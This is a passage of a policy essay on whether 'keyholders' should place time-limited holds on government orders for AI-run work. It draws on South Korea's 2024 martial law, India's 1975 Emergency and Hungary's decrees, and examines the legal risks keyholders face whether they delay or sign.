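The ventilator orders pass the label rule only if keyholders apply it to the power the government used. That power, Title I of the Defense Production Act, doesn't require an emergency, but a declared emergency had already been in force for two weeks. If keyholders had instead held every order issued during a declared emergency, they would have delayed intensive care equipment.

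The threat against Anthropic was not an order, and lawyers disagreed about whether one would have been legal. A label rule misses the threat because it did not rest on an emergency power. The feature rule covers it only because that rule includes orders that allow use against domestic opponents, even if the government announces no such use. Hegseth wanted the company to accept "any lawful use", which would have removed its ban on mass surveillance. He may well have had no plan to surveil anyone in the country, but a hold would still have given Congress or a court time to decide whether the ban should end.

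The rules would differ more on some orders outside the table. A label rule would have missed an order under Germany's Enabling Act and about a fifth of India's MISA detentions. It would also have held jobs that were harmless but connected with Hungary's decrees on fuel prices and farm loans.

The feature rule has an unfair advantage in this comparison because its features came from these same cases. It would do worse on orders that nobody had studied beforehand. The sample also consists of famous orders, and a third of them are clear power grabs. If only 1 in 100 orders is abusive, most of the orders that either rule holds will be honest, even if the rule catches every abusive one.

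### What a hold can achieve

In South Korea, a six-hour hold would have outlasted martial law. If the martial law command had sent an unlock order at 22:40 to locate the 14 people, the hold would have run until 04:40, ten minutes after the cabinet lifted martial law.

Some of the soldiers did something similar without a written rule. According to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, they hesitated when citizens blocked their way with bare hands, which gave legislators time to gather. One legislator said some troops sent to an election commission building wasted time eating noodles at a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the military and police carried out their duties passively.

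If AI systems took over the soldiers' part of the work, they would remove the delay caused by soldiers hesitating before a crowd. A hold by the keyholders could restore some of that delay, and more reliably, because it wouldn't depend on how each person felt that night.

But the delay helped because Yoon gave in to the Assembly's vote. According to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, another South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. If Yoon had done the same, the keyholders would have had a clear legal reason to refuse when their hold ended, but soldiers would still have been in the streets.

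India's Emergency lasted 635 days. A ten-day hold beginning with the proclamation on 25 June 1975 would have covered less than 2 per cent of it and ended before parliament voted. A longer hold would have ended when a parliament whose opposition leaders were in prison approved the proclamation, or when the Supreme Court ruled against the detainees.

A hold could still have done some good in the first few days. Refusing to help track down Gandhi's remaining opponents on the night of the arrests would have given some of them time to hide or find a lawyer, and a keyholder abroad could have told foreign newspapers about the request. After the first week, a longer hold would have achieved little.

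In the formula, L was small for India even though the Emergency did enormous damage, because a hold would have prevented so little of it. If a hold averts only a tenth of the loss assumed earlier, L falls from 50C to 5C, and the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. Public evidence would arguably have met even that threshold, since a court had disqualified the prime minister and her opponents were in jail. The same evidence would have given keyholders a case for refusing when the hold ran out.

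Keyholders therefore need to decide in advance what happens when a hold expires. If they sign unless someone has objected, a government can get their signatures by silencing objectors for ten days. But requiring someone to confirm the order first would let a court that is slow for innocent reasons block an honest government. A sensible compromise is to sign after a free vote or an independent ruling in the government's favour, and otherwise to require a court order. A vote should count as free only if the opposition could attend, which rules out the Indian parliament's vote.

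### The keyholder's legal exposure during a hold

In most legal systems, keyholders who delay obeying an order may be breaking the law, and how soon depends on the power behind it. An American company can usually fit a short hold into the time it has to answer a rated order, unless the agency invokes emergency preparedness. If the hold outlasts the deadline, the company's directors risk up to a year in prison, compared with up to twenty years for wilfully defying an IEEPA order. A hold that applies only to government orders may also count as discrimination.

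Keyholders would have been more exposed in the other cases. In Berlin in July 1932 or India in 1975, a keyholder who waited could have ended up in prison, and in Hungary a commissioner could have replaced the managers and signed. South Korea's constitution lets a president under martial law relax the usual requirement for arrest warrants, so a keyholder in Seoul might have spent the hold in jail.

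Signing also carries a legal risk, as several South Korean officials discovered. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the judges held that declaring martial law to obstruct the Assembly can be insurrection even if it looks like an exercise of constitutional authority. Yoon claimed that he had only wanted to warn the nation, but the court treated this as evidence that he meant to paralyse parliament (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He still maintains that the decree was lawful, and the ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

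The court also punished people who had carried out his orders. It sentenced the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to twelve years and the head of the Seoul police to ten (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). It acquitted two other defendants for lack of evidence. The Constitutional Court had already removed Cho from office for sending officers to block legislators, according to Newsday (2025).

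The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, was closer to the position of someone asked to flip a switch. Yoon had told him to cut electricity and water to critical news organisations, and he asked the fire chief to cooperate. In May 2026 an appeals court raised his sentence to nine years, finding that he had known martial law was illegal (The Korea Herald's *Appeals court sentences ex-interior minister to 9 years over martial law role*). The judges could not establish that the fire chief had passed the request on. But they found that Lee had caused numerous firefighters "considerable mental distress" by implicating them in the insurrection (CNA's *Seoul court extends ex-minister's term in martial law case*).

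These were senior officials with a direct part in the plan, so their sentences are weak evidence of how a court would treat an auditing firm that signed for one job. A keyholder who signs also faces a trial only if the power grab fails. One who waits may be arrested the same night, and frightened people will usually give more weight to the nearer danger.

A legislature could reduce that pressure by making a hold lawful. American law already shields companies that obey orders under the Defense Production Act. A similar statute could protect keyholders who follow a published hold, if they answer the government's questions and sign once an independent body has confirmed the order. A US president could not set such a statute aside merely by declaring an emergency, but Hungary's government could have suspended it by decree in 2020.
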